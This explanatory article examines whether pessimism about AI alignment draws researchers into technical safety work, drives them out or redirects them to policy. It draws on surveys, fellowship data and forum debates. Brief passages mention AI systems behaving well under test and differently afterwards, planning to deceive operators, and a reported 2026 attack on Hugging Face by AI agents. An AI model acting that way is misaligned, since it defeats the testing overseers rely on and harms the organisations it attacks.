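# How pessimism about AI alignment affects who joins, stays in and leaves technical research

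## What alignment pessimism is and how it could affect a research career

Alignment pessimism is the belief that AI alignment is very hard and that researchers probably will not solve it in time. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers or users intend, even when the systems are more capable than people. Many people who work on the problem are pessimists, and they disagree about whether pessimism increases or reduces the number of people doing the research.

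Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, gives one reason to think alignment is hard: testing can reveal failures in a system, but it cannot prove that no serious ones remain, and nobody yet has a comprehensive way to guarantee good behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Greater capability makes this worse, because a system that can tell when people are watching could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. Pessimism about solving alignment in time also depends partly on timelines, which are estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed people across most intellectual work. Someone who expects that to take forty years can think the problem is very hard and still expect a solution in time.

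Technical research is the scientific and engineering work on making AI systems safe. For example, Sampura Research, a new non-profit from former Google researchers, plans to build a "judge" that helps AI companies stop their models from going rogue, according to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*. An AI model would do part of the judging and might bring in a human when its confidence is low. The founders want to compare this hybrid with AI-only judges and with human reviewers to find out where human input helps most. Other technical researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations (interpretability) or use mathematics to study how goal-directed systems reason (agent foundations). Governance work (on laws, standards, institutions and treaties) and pause advocacy (campaigning to slow or halt the development of more capable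 AI) are separate occupations.

People in the field often sum up their outlook as p(doom), their estimate of the probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) defines it as the probability that AI kills us all. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (February 2026), from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the median respondent gave at least 5%, and between a third and a half gave 10% or more. It also reports a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average, and people with strong forecasting records put it at 0.38%. None of these groups consists specifically of safety researchers, and the questions differed, so the figures show little beyond the range of opinion.

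### Three beliefs under one word

When someone calls a researcher a pessimist, they may mean that the researcher believes any of these:

- Catastrophe is likely.
- Alignment is hard.
- More research would change little.

A person can easily hold one of these beliefs without the others. Someone may think alignment is very hard but catastrophe is unlikely, because she expects governments to stop the most dangerous projects. Another person may find catastrophe likely even though he thinks alignment is fairly easy, because he expects someone to order a perfectly obedient system to design a weapon. Even a complete optimist can believe that more research would change little, if he thinks companies will solve the problem anyway for commercial reasons. Alignment pessimism, as defined above, is a claim about difficulty and time. It usually raises a person's p(doom), but it doesn't settle how much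 an extra researcher could do. It is also different from a gloomy mood, since people can hold all three beliefs and still be cheerful.

Career advisers already keep the beliefs apart. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* makes five claims. Four concern the danger: people will probably build AI systems with long-term goals, such systems may seek power, they could succeed, and developers might build them without enough safeguards. The other is that work on the problem is "neglected and tractable", meaning that few people do it and that more of it would help. A reader can accept all four claims about the danger and still reject the claim about tractability. The reason for hope in 80,000 Hours' February article is that humans are choosing to design and deploy these systems, and so have some influence over the result. This is a reasonable argument that somebody could change the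 outcome, but a weaker one that a technical researcher could, because the people who choose what to deploy mostly run companies.

Three invented researchers show why the distinction matters for a career.

| Researcher | Risk without more research | Risk with more research | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| B | 95% | 94% | 1 point |
| C | 95% | 75% | 20 points |

Ask B and C for their p(doom) and both will answer 95%. Yet C has twice as much reason to join as A, who is far less worried, and B has a tenth as much as A. What bears on the decision is a difference between two probabilities:

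reduction = P(catastrophe without more research) − P(catastrophe with more research)

A stated p(doom) gives at most one of the two terms, and it is often unclear which. C might well assume the research will go ahead and say 75%, while B, assuming the same, would say 94%. They would then seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is, although they disagree only about how much research can help.

One person's share of the reduction is much smaller. If 1,000 researchers contribute equally to B's one-point reduction, each lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. Across eight billion people, that is still an expected 80,000 lives saved, compared with 1.6 million on C's figures. So B's beliefs do not strictly make research pointless, and someone who chose a career by expected value alone (adding up the possible consequences, each weighted by its probability) might still join the field. But probably not many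 people can work for years with odds that low.

B will also compare research with the alternatives. If B thinks a treaty campaign of the same size could lower p(doom) from 95% to 85%, B has a good reason to leave research even if B's estimate is still 95%.

### Entry, persistence and redirection

Pessimism could affect a research career at three points: entry (joining technical research), persistence (staying in it) and redirection (leaving it for other work on AI risk, such as governance or pause advocacy). Some people leave for unrelated jobs, which ends their persistence but doesn't count as redirection. People who change employers but continue technical research, as Sampura's founders did when they left Google, still count as persisting.

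Marketplace's reporter met people making several of these choices at a San Francisco picnic about slowing AI down. Matthew Khoriaty had turned down a software engineering job at Amazon, at nearly $200,000 a year, for a fellowship with the AI safety non-profit Pivotal at a third of the pay. Elliot Callender, who was more pessimistic, had demonstrated in front of OpenAI for more than a month and wanted a complete stop to advanced AI development. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches how AI agents collaborate, was questioning her plans for a PhD. Khoriaty's choice looks like entry. Callender's would count as redirection only if he had done technical research before. Three people are too few to generalize from, but they show that people who share a sense of urgency can make quite different decisions.

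Growth in the number of people joining technical research can hide the loss of people already in it. Suppose a field of 1,000 technical researchers gains 300 newcomers in a year and loses 200 of its original members, 120 of them to policy work. If the 200 were the people who supervised newcomers, the field may well get less research done than before, even though alarm seems to have raised its headcount to 1,100. A survey that asks the original members whether they still work on AI risk would also overstate retention, because 92% would say yes when only 80% still do technical research. The 120 who moved to policy are lost to technical research but still contribute to the wider effort to reduce the risk.

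Pessimists may be common in a field even if pessimism didn't lead them to join it. Suppose a survey finds that safety researchers have a higher p(doom) than other computer scientists. Alarm may have made them join, but the result would be the same if one social circle supplied both the belief and the job offers, or if optimists left for better-paid work. A pattern that comes from who enters or stays in a group, without any change in its members, is called a selection effect. It can hide the harm pessimism does as well as exaggerate its influence. Suppose 50 people like B and 50 like C all have a p(doom) of 95%, and 40 of the Bs and 5 of the Cs quit over a few years. A survey of the 55 who remain will find that 45 of them, or 82%, think research could help a great deal. Nobody has changed their mind, but because most of the Bs quit before the survey, a reader might wrongly conclude that deep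 pessimism leaves people hopeful. Telling these explanations apart would require following the same people from before they joined until after some of them left.

### The path into the field, and how many people are on it

People usually enter technical research through a student group or an introductory course, followed by a fellowship, which gives newcomers a few months of supervised research training. Some then get jobs at an AI company, a non-profit, a university or a government institute. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) is a personal directory of programmes open to people outside the usual academic and company hiring channels. Larkin writes that most of them require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning. The programmes run once or twice a year with short application windows, and many of the cohorts for the coming winter had closed by October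 2026. Someone alarmed by the news in October may therefore have to wait months to act on it, which makes it hard to match a rise in alarm to a rise in entry. The directory also lists the Longitude DC Intensive, a training programme for technical people who redirect into policy.

Acting on a belief requires people to give up more as they move along this path. A student who joins a reading group gives up a few evenings, whereas Khoriaty gave up about two thirds of a salary. The same degree of pessimism could plausibly lead someone to take a course but not to go any further.

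Estimates of how many people work in the field are rough. A 2025 analysis estimated the staff of each organisation and added them up, reaching about 1,100 full-time staff, a little over half of them in technical work. 80,000 Hours cites this figure but warns that it is probably too low, because the analysis covers only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. 80,000 Hours' own estimate, the latest available, is that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd, going by his knowledge of the organisations, puts the number working on misalignment alone in the thousands, not the tens of thousands. He adds that 80,000 Hours has commissioned newer estimates but not published them. His figure and 80,000 Hours' estimate come from the same circle, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

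Estimates of the number of safety researchers depend heavily on who counts as one. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough count of safety staff at the leading AI companies. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, gives her total as about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at four companies, including some 200 at OpenAI. The 2025 analysis counted only 25 at OpenAI. Hiring in the months between the two counts can hardly explain so large a gap, so the definitions must differ a good deal.

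The field has almost certainly grown, though. An earlier 80,000 Hours estimate, in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, was about 400 people, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. The field is still small enough for a modest number of people joining or leaving to matter. If the 2025 analysis is roughly right about the number of technical staff, sixty departures would remove a tenth of them.

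People disagree about how pessimism affects the number of alignment researchers. Some think alarm draws people in, because capable people join when they believe the danger is grave and too few others are working on it. Others think hopelessness drives researchers out, because few people can do careful work for years on a problem they don't expect to solve. A third view is that pessimists mostly keep working on the risk but move to governance or pause advocacy, because they no longer expect research to finish in time. A fourth is that pessimism has fairly little effect, because the number of researchers depends on the number of jobs, mentors and grants.

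## The view that alarm brings researchers in

People who think alarm brings in researchers argue that many outsiders hear so much talk about AI risk that they wrongly assume plenty of researchers are working on it. On this view, some of these outsiders would change careers if they were told how few researchers there are and how far those few are from a solution, but reassurance would not lead them to switch.

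### The career-advice argument

Career advisers have developed this argument in the most detail. Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, gives the general rule: look for problems that are big, solvable and neglected, because an extra person can achieve the most there. For advanced AI, the steps are roughly these:

1. AI companies may well build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across most intellectual work) within about ten years.
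2. The result could be catastrophic.
3. Few people are working to prevent that.
4. More work would lower the risk.
5. So a capable person can probably do more good here than in a crowded field.

80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives steps 1 to 3 as the reasons for concentrating on AGI. For step 3, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on alignment and control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned) at around 1,000, with only tens working on many other AI risks. That is lower than Todd's estimate.

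Step 5 follows from step 3 because the first people in a field take the most promising projects, which leads to diminishing returns. One simple model is that every doubling of the field brings the same amount of progress. An extra person among N researchers then adds about k/N, where k is a constant, so each successful round of recruitment weakens the case for the next. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* estimated in 2022 that the field had around 300 people. If there are 1,000 now, a newcomer adds only 30% as much as a newcomer did then. The two estimates may not cover the same group, though, and a young field might not have diminishing returns if newcomers make each other more productive.

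Urgency can also draw people into AI safety. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, published in November 2026, Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts 80,000 Hours' podcast, asked people with good jobs in other causes, such as global health, to plan a switch to AI safety that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She used to answer "maybe" when such people asked whether they should move. She stopped hedging because she thinks AI companies may soon hand over AI development to their own models, and that a point of no return could come within 12 to 18 months of the article's publication.

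She uses a calculation from Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work and of 80,000 Hours. If there is one year left and switching takes three months, a recruit gets nine useful months, so waiting a month wastes 1/9 of them, or 11%. With ten years left, the same delay would waste 1/117, or less than 1%. The pressure to move now therefore comes much more from short timelines than from a high p(doom).

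Rodriguez also tells her audience that the fight isn't hopeless. She points to a California law that makes the biggest AI companies report how they manage certain risks, and to Anthropic and OpenAI letting independent evaluators test their models. Other articles from 80,000 Hours (2026) that autumn also mixed alarm and hope, including Rob Wiblin's *Feel powerless about AI risk? Here are 7 concrete projects millions can help with*. Step 4 needs this kind of support.

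However, most of what these appeals recommend isn't technical research. Zabel wants most people to influence AI companies, influence policy that can move fast, or do safety research that produces useful results quickly. 80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* is for marketers, event planners and former officials as much as for scientists. 80,000 Hours says it has helped over 1,000 people move into work on AI risk, but that includes people in policy and communications as well as researchers, and some would presumably have moved without help. Urgency could be bringing people into the wider field but relatively few into technical research. It also leads many people to consider switching without doing so. Advisers told Rodriguez that people drop out reasonably often once they see how much work a switch takes.

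### Bad news with a remedy

One essay from 2023 aimed the argument squarely at technical people. Its author compared about 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning, and noted that OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems had about seven members in a company of 400. The author then went through the main lines of research and found all of them inadequate:

- Mathematical theory was too remote from deep learning, which had advanced mostly by experiment.
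- Interpretability might yield insights, but probably too late if AGI came soon.
- Training models on human ratings, the companies' usual method, would fail once people could no longer judge the models' work.
- Using AI systems to help supervise more capable ones was the most plausible plan, but it amounted to improvising and hoping for enough time.

Yet the author was optimistic about AI risk overall and rejected the label of doomer. The author argued that slow progress was almost no evidence that alignment was insoluble, because the effort so far wouldn't have been enough to build GPT-4 either. Researchers who once had only thought experiments could increasingly run experiments on real models. The author also expected society to start taking the risk seriously very suddenly, as it had with Covid in early 2020, and wanted the best machine-learning researchers to join an effort on the scale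 of the American vaccine programme.

A reader who accepts all this will believe, like researcher C in the table above, that the risk is very high but research could lower it a lot. The point about small effort was fair in 2023, though it gets weaker with time. If 300 people fail to solve a hard problem, that's little reason to think nobody can, but pessimism about the problem itself becomes more reasonable if several thousand people work on it for years and still fail.

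One commenter called the essay galvanizing and agreed with about 80% of it, but rejected the claim that alignment is solvable. The commenter concluded that people worried about AI should put much more effort into slowing or stopping its development. This is only one person's reaction, but given the argument, we would expect anyone who rejects step 4 to recommend something other than technical research.

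### Excitement, meaning and strain

Alarm may also attract people for reasons that have little to do with calculating their impact. On an 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, Rodriguez told Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, that she had felt a kind of high when she first came to believe in existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). She felt she had learned something true and important that few people took seriously, and the ideas interested her the way good science fiction does. Talking to therapists who treat people in the field gave her the impression that this is common. Greenberg agreed, and said people are drawn to special knowledge about the fate of the world, which can also give them meaning and a community.

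If special knowledge is a big part of the attraction, the attraction should fade as more people share the worry. Rodriguez writes that most Americans already think the technology is moving too fast, so a student who joins now joins a less exclusive group than one who joined in 2016.

The high may not last, either. The therapists also described a chronic, low-grade state of emergency that can set in later, and 45% of respondents in Greenberg's survey of people working on AI risk and similar problems had considered cutting back or leaving. In a forum discussion of that survey, one person replied that the same conviction, that the stakes are enormous and too few others are helping, makes people change careers and work hard and also makes them anxious.

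If that reply is right, a survey in which the most committed people were also the most distressed would not show that distress motivates anyone. Toning down the message to spare people anxiety would also mean losing some recruits, although advisers could still encourage those who join to rest.

### What AI researchers did after hearing the arguments

Some older evidence comes closer to testing the view. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Nearly all of them had submitted papers to one of two large machine-learning conferences. Gates presented and discussed arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous, then emailed 86 of the researchers five to six months later, and 82 replied. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) reports that 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it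 had caused them to do something new at work.

Those are high numbers for a single conversation. But 15% is only about a dozen people, and none of them had said during the interview that they would be interested in alignment research. Of the 55 interviewees who answered that question, 13 were potentially interested. Neither agreement with the risk arguments nor a researcher's timelines predicted whether the conversation would have a meaningful effect months later. These results fit poorly with a simple version of the view, in which people accept that the danger is real and then act on it.

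Timelines did seem to matter, since researchers who expected AGI sooner were more interested in alignment work, and believing it would happen at all was almost a prerequisite for concern. Even so, when Gates asked whether they would do such work, many may have taken the question as a practical one about whether they were free to take on a project close to their current research. Gates concluded that anyone hoping to recruit them should bring concrete problems related to what they already do.

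Gates's study had no comparison group, relied on researchers' own reports of how they were affected, and examined many correlations without correcting for multiple comparisons. It also took place before ChatGPT, when expecting AGI soon was less common than it is now.

In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers, picked at random from those with papers at three conferences, to rate introductory texts and talks. The researchers scored each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. *More Is Different for AI*, a blog series by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, came first of eight. A talk by Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last. Gates and Burns report that some researchers, in written comments, disliked philosophical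 approaches and "an emphasis on fears", and wanted empirical evidence.

The ratings don't show that alarm puts researchers off, because they didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, and an author can score well by avoiding anything controversial. One commenter pointed out that Steinhardt barely mentions alignment, and guessed that a typical reader would carry on with their career unaffected. Gates's own talk, which dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout, came second. Another commenter suspected that status explained much of the result, since people may call an argument insightful when it comes from a respected colleague but speculative when it comes from a stranger. The test had only 28 respondents and didn't swap the authors' names, so its results can't be used to separate these explanations.

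### Applications to training programmes

Newcomers may well react differently from established researchers, and far more of them now apply for training. In *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, Kidd (2025) wrote in September 2025 that applications to MATS, a research fellowship he helps to run, were growing by 70% a year. He later relayed that the application rate at BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, was multiplying by 4.7 every year.

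Both organisations recruit with a sense of urgency. MATS calls reducing risks from unaligned AI one of the world's most urgent problems, and BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* describes the organisation as building "the workforce that protects humanity". BlueDot's faster growth would be consistent with alarm mostly persuading people to take first steps that require little commitment, though better advertising could also explain it. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and says that hundreds of them now work on making AI go well, presumably less than a tenth.

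More applications don't necessarily mean more researchers. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 cohort, reports that 2,203 people applied, 804 reached mentor review, and 126 received offers. The acceptance rate was 5.7%, down from reportedly about 15% around 2024. If alarm had doubled the applications, MATS would still have had about 120 places.

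There is little sign so far that a larger pool produces better fellows. In a companion analysis, MATS (2026) found that mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over the four cohorts before summer 2026. However, mentors may expect more each year, so steady ratings could hide some improvement.

Applications for that summer closed on 18 January 2026, four months after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Kidd's growth rate of 70% a year dates from just before the book came out, so it can serve as a rough baseline. At that rate, 2,203 applications would mean about 1,300 a year earlier. If the real number was well below 1,300, growth sped up, but not necessarily because of the book, since MATS deliberately over-recruited at the first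 stage of this cohort.

The summer 2026 figures can't show any effect of the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI later identified as its own. Applications for the winter 2027 MATS round, which closed on 6 September 2026, would be better evidence.

Applicants' stated motives are hard to use as evidence because MATS selects on something close to them. Applicants rank AI risks, and MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes scoring each ranking from 0 to 100 by how well it matches a reference order. The exercise is partly meant to find people who want to work on AI safety for the right reasons, so applicants have an incentive to sound worried about the right things. A survey of admitted fellows would also probably find more agreement with MATS about the risks than a survey of all applicants, even if the fellowship changed nobody's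 mind.

Money and prestige could explain much of the same growth. MATS pays $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. Anthropic's four-month fellowship pays $3,850 a week in the United States, or about $16,700 a month, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*. More than 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers or other public work. A student who wants a job at an AI company has good reason to apply even if AI doesn't frighten them.

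The timing of the field's growth also fits a general boom in AI. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) reports that the number of technical safety staff grew slowly from 2010 to 2020 and rapidly since. 80,000 Hours has argued since 2016 that AI could be catastrophic, about four years before the rapid growth began. Perhaps the argument became persuasive only when AI systems became impressive, or perhaps the same systems attracted people by bringing in money and jobs. Comparing applications to safety fellowships with applications to ordinary machine-learning programmes would help separate these explanations, since a general boom should raise both. Money is less likely to explain why people take pay cuts like Khoriaty's, although a fellowship that leads to a job at an AI company could make up the loss fairly quickly.

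## The view that hopelessness drives researchers out

A researcher who joins out of alarm still has to get through years of work that may come to nothing. People who think hopelessness drives researchers out expect many to give up along the way. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes how people often do nothing when none of their options has a decent chance of success, even though some are still better than others. An alignment researcher in that position might quit and fall into a paralysing depression, or take a job at a big technology company and spend the salary on short-term pleasures.

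At least some researchers are pessimistic enough that hopelessness could drive them out. One forum writer joked that an AI safety retreat seemed to have two kinds of researcher, those who thought most AI safety research was useless and those who thought all of it was. These researchers were still attending the retreat, so people can evidently stay in the field after losing hope in it.

### An aim that doesn't depend on winning

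The best-known attempt to keep pessimists working was a post by Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic of them. He published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on the forum LessWrong on 1 April 2022. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the alignment non-profit he co-founded. He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment, or even try very hard.

He thought interpretability research might one day let someone at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, warn that a system could be planning to deceive its operators. He expected that managers would ask what to do about it and nobody would know. They would then carry on, because the warning was uncertain and other companies were close behind. If DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, he expected Facebook's AI researchers to destroy the world perhaps a year later.

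In this story some researchers do their jobs well and everyone dies anyway. Yudkowsky saw that this would make it hard to stay motivated, since doubling humanity's chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%". He suggested that people aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he measured by the log odds of survival:

odds of survival = P(survival) / P(catastrophe)

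dignity gained, in bits = log₂(odds afterwards / odds before)

Doubling the odds always adds one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 0.001% to 0.002% is worth about one bit, and so is raising it from 33% to 50%, although the second increase is about 17,000 times bigger in percentage points. For the invented researchers in the first table above, research does a tenth as much good on B's figures as on A's in percentage points, but more than a third as much in bits (0.28 against 0.78). A pessimist who counts bits can therefore see progress that would look negligible in percentage points.

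Bits can mislead people choosing between risky plans, however. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.001%. Plan X is certain to double it. Plan Y has a one-in-ten chance of raising it to 1%, and otherwise does nothing. Both plans gain about one bit on average. But the overall chance of survival is about 0.1% under Y, fifty times the 0.002% under X. Dignity is probably more useful for staying motivated than for choosing a project.

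Yudkowsky meant it as more than consolation. He thought his picture could be wrong somewhere, and that people who had kept doing sound work would be best placed to use any unexpected good news. He also wanted to stop people from basing their hopes on convenient assumptions. Someone who says "my plan has to work, or we're all dead anyway" can easily say the same about the next obstacle. Five such assumptions, each with an independent one-in-five chance of being true, would all hold only once in 3,125 cases.

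His own history fits the view only partly, because his burnout came from a period when he had more hope. He wrote that he had worked hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, and had burned himself out to some degree. By 2022 he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard, since he thought the world was probably ending whatever he did.

### How readers replied

The post drew more than 500 comments. One reader wrote that it had brought them to tears. They guessed that such ideas hurt something like 10% to 40% of AI researchers "pretty badly", but admitted they knew little about researchers' usual state of mind. Another said they couldn't face the facts without feeling terrible and were going drinking. A commenter called AI_WAIFU rejected the attitude, saying it amounted to giving up, and expected to fight harder for a future they wanted than for dignity.

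Other readers had the opposite reaction. One said the post and an alignment proposal they found unworkable had convinced them that nobody knew what to do, so they would try to solve alignment themselves. They planned to spend four days on it that month and then probably treat it as a hobby, because they knew of no suitable organisations in Europe. Another decided they couldn't leave the problem to the experts.

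The same message can recruit some people and distress others, but the comments can't show which is more common. Someone who had quit in despair would have little reason to comment, and none of the distressed readers above said they had left a research job.

Some people took the post for a statement of MIRI's policy. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, corrected them in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. He wrote that the only jokes were the title and the final answer, which pretends that the whole post is an April Fool's joke. *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity* lists earlier examples from late 2021, which supports him. According to Bensinger, MIRI's research leaders did mostly think humanity's chances were very low, but not every researcher there put them below 5%, staff did not have to think in terms of dignity, and MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk.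 A small staff survey he had run a year earlier included some less extreme estimates.

One reader told Bensinger that some people felt "hung out to dry" because Yudkowsky seemed to think most other approaches would fail but hadn't told anyone what to do instead. Bensinger, writing two years before MIRI changed its own strategy, recommended looking for new approaches to alignment, making AI models easier to understand, and building teams that could act quickly on good news. He wanted more people to try to solve the problem, even if they started out pessimistic.

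### Playing to your outs

In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish assumed that Yudkowsky was right about the odds and looked for a better way to keep people working. The phrase "dying with dignity" made him think of terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. He preferred "play to your outs", an expression from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly can work out which cards would still turn the game around (their "outs") and plan for one of them to come up. For AI, this means focusing on scenarios where success is possible, such as by searching for alignment methods that might work, finding exceptionally talented researchers, or looking for policies that buy time.

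Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a more motivating name. Several commenters on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* doubted this. They argued that a card player can know what is in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways AI could go well, so someone who settles on one might ruin others without noticing. One commenter also doubted that the advice would work for a hundred people at once, because they would pick different outs and get in each other's way.

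Ladish wrote in his replies that he had talked the day before to a leading alignment researcher, who said Yudkowsky's constant talk that every plan would fail had hurt their motivation. Ladish was pretty sure that the effect was real but unsure how big it was. This is a second-hand report about one unnamed person, who apparently hadn't left.

Bensinger expected many people to do better work if they thought day to day about outs, the ways things could still go well. He had needed to mourn for a while himself, in 2017, but he didn't find mourning the right mood for hour-to-hour work. If other people are like him, much of the harm may come from how often researchers dwell on the odds, and a pessimist could avoid some of it without becoming more optimistic.

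### The 5% and 95% thresholds

*Reflections on My Own Missing Mood*, which appeared three weeks after Yudkowsky's post, argues that extreme pessimism also keeps people from starting. Its author, an optimist, begins with crisis fatigue. People hear about so many crises that they have to ignore most of them, and it makes sense to ignore a crisis that is unlikely or that nobody can prevent. So anyone who wants the public or AI researchers to act should give them the impression that both of these are true:

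- P(catastrophe without action) > 5%
- P(catastrophe with action) < 95%

The author thinks that otherwise people have no reason to act, and may as well turn to another crisis or enjoy the time they have left.

This doesn't work as a rule for deciding what to do, because both thresholds concern the level of risk rather than how much difference action makes.

| Risk without action | Risk with action | Reduction | Meets both thresholds? |
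|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 3 points | No |
| 97% | 96% | 1 point | No |
| 95% | 94% | 1 point | Yes |
| 85% | 85% | None | Yes |
| 4% | 1% | 3 points | No |

Someone who thinks a one-point reduction, or an expected 80 million lives saved, is worth a career has as much reason to act at 97% as at 95%, and three times as much at 99%. Yet under the thresholds, she should give up at both 97% and 99%. The essay later supports her reasoning by saying that raising the chance of a wonderful future by a fraction of a percent would be worth trillions of lives.

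The 85% row comes from a real exchange in which the author asked a commenter for their p(doom) with action. The commenter gave a 15% chance of avoiding doom, "action or no action". They thought action was possible but didn't know who would act or how. This person meets both thresholds and still has no obvious reason to join.

The 5% and 95% thresholds make more sense as one person's guess about psychology. People may well stop listening when told that disaster is almost certain, but the author chose round numbers and offers no data to show at what probability this happens.

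Another commenter replied that pessimism helps people choose what to work on, because a researcher who learns that an approach is doomed can switch to a better one. Trying many approaches at once may work if alignment is five times harder than we might hope, but if it is 100,000 times harder, researchers will also have to abandon bad approaches quickly. The commenter acknowledged some dangers, including that a few researchers might get discouraged enough to quit, but didn't give any examples of people who had.

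### Two routes to burnout

*Burnout, depression, and AI safety*, a forum post with mental health advice, claims that people in AI safety usually burn out from lack of hope, not from overwork. If you don't expect your work to succeed and think you will die if it fails, you are likely to be miserable, even if the small chance of success makes the work worthwhile. The author knows many people who took weeks or months off and then had exactly the same problem, because time off doesn't make their research more likely to succeed.

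The author advises researchers to first work out whether their work could help. If it's too unlikely to help, they should stop doing it, which implies that some researchers who feel hopeless should leave. If it's a long shot worth taking, they should choose work they enjoy for its own sake, spend a few minutes a day imagining success, and look for more hopeful company.

Depression can also cause hopelessness. To tell which came first, the author suggests asking whether you feel hopeless about other things too, and whether your mood and your view of AI safety got worse together. Someone who felt fine for years while thinking that nothing in AI safety was likely to work probably has another reason for feeling bad now. Such people are also evidence against the simple theory that low odds of success are enough to cause burnout. The claim that hopelessness is the usual cause rests on one author's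 observations, with no count of cases.

In late 2022, a student about to drop out of Stanford to work on alignment proposed a second cause in *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*. The student hypothesized that people burn out when a community constantly hints that they aren't good enough and never can be. The student was reacting to a post that seemed to sort people by research ability and send the weaker ones to do something else, although one commenter said the post contained no such blanket advice. The hypothesis too was an impression, and the student had no idea whether burnout was worse in the community than elsewhere.

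A commenter connected this to the stakes, describing people who can't shake the thoughts that the world will still burn and that they are not good enough to stop it. The first thought makes a day off feel like a betrayal of the future, and the second makes no amount of work feel sufficient. Someone who thinks this way might stay in research long after they should have rested or left, and then break down.

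The two routes probably affect different people. Researcher B, who thinks research can barely lower the risk, is more exposed to the first. Researcher C, who thinks it can lower the risk by 20 points, is more exposed to the second, because a duty to do research makes sense only if research can help. So persuading C that the work matters even more could make things worse for C.

At a workshop in 2015, a senior person told one commenter that they were probably not smart enough for alignment. The commenter had studied mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for nearly seven months, and stayed only because other senior people encouraged them. Two years later, the person who had discouraged them admitted to having been wrong. Another commenter had heard from researchers that it may take a year or two to evaluate someone's research, which makes early judgements like this risky.

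Others defended telling people the truth about their chances. One argued that medicine filters people at every stage and that bad alignment work can do harm. A former researcher wished they had given up earlier. Another commenter thought beginners who love the work may improve, and worried more about people who do it without enthusiasm, out of a vague sense of obligation. If that's right, recruiting people through alarm alone will bring in some of those most likely to burn out.

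### What a psychotherapist sees

Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety, has described the problems he sees in six short portraits. Four of them bear on people's careers:

- Dmitry, a student, thinks about AI safety all the time and neglects the rest of his life. He burns out, then gets depressed because he can't work.
- Ezra, a recent graduate, finds everyone in the field intimidatingly talented. Every organisation he applies to rejects him, and he takes a job elsewhere to pay the bills.
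- Bella is anxious because nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how to align it. Her own therapist treats the fear as irrational, which makes it worse.
- Alex quits a start-up that works on ageing, because he expects AGI either to destroy humanity or to stop ageing anyway.

Chang, who works on interpretability at an AI company, feels alienated from people who don't share his concern. Francesca, a computer scientist, doubts her worries because many leading scientists don't share them.

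Nobody in the six portraits leaves technical research because alignment looks unsolvable. Bella comes closest to hopelessness, and Alex leaves a different field because of his beliefs. Dmitry's problem looks a lot like overwork, which the post on burnout says is not its usual cause. Ezra fits the second route, although he might have stayed if somebody had hired him. The therapists who talked to Rodriguez described a chronic sense of emergency, which sounds more like strain than despair.

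Ivanov says he sees these problems far more often in clients who work on AI safety than in his other clients. He gives no figures, and a therapist mostly meets people who want help. A survey like Greenberg's is a better way to measure how common these problems are.

### Whether pessimists should keep quiet

Even if gloom harms researchers, pessimists object to hiding their estimates to protect morale, because doing so would mislead people about their careers. Suppose a pessimist would choose a treaty campaign over research, but encourages a student by telling her that research could lower the risk by 20 percentage points. She may then spend years on the project the pessimist considers less useful. Colleagues who find out will have no reason to trust the pessimist's optimism about anything else.

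Yudkowsky similarly argued in his post that if good people lie to keep others calm, their statements stop being informative and nobody can use them to coordinate. Bensinger objected to holding pessimistic estimates to a higher standard than optimistic ones, since both are claims about the world.

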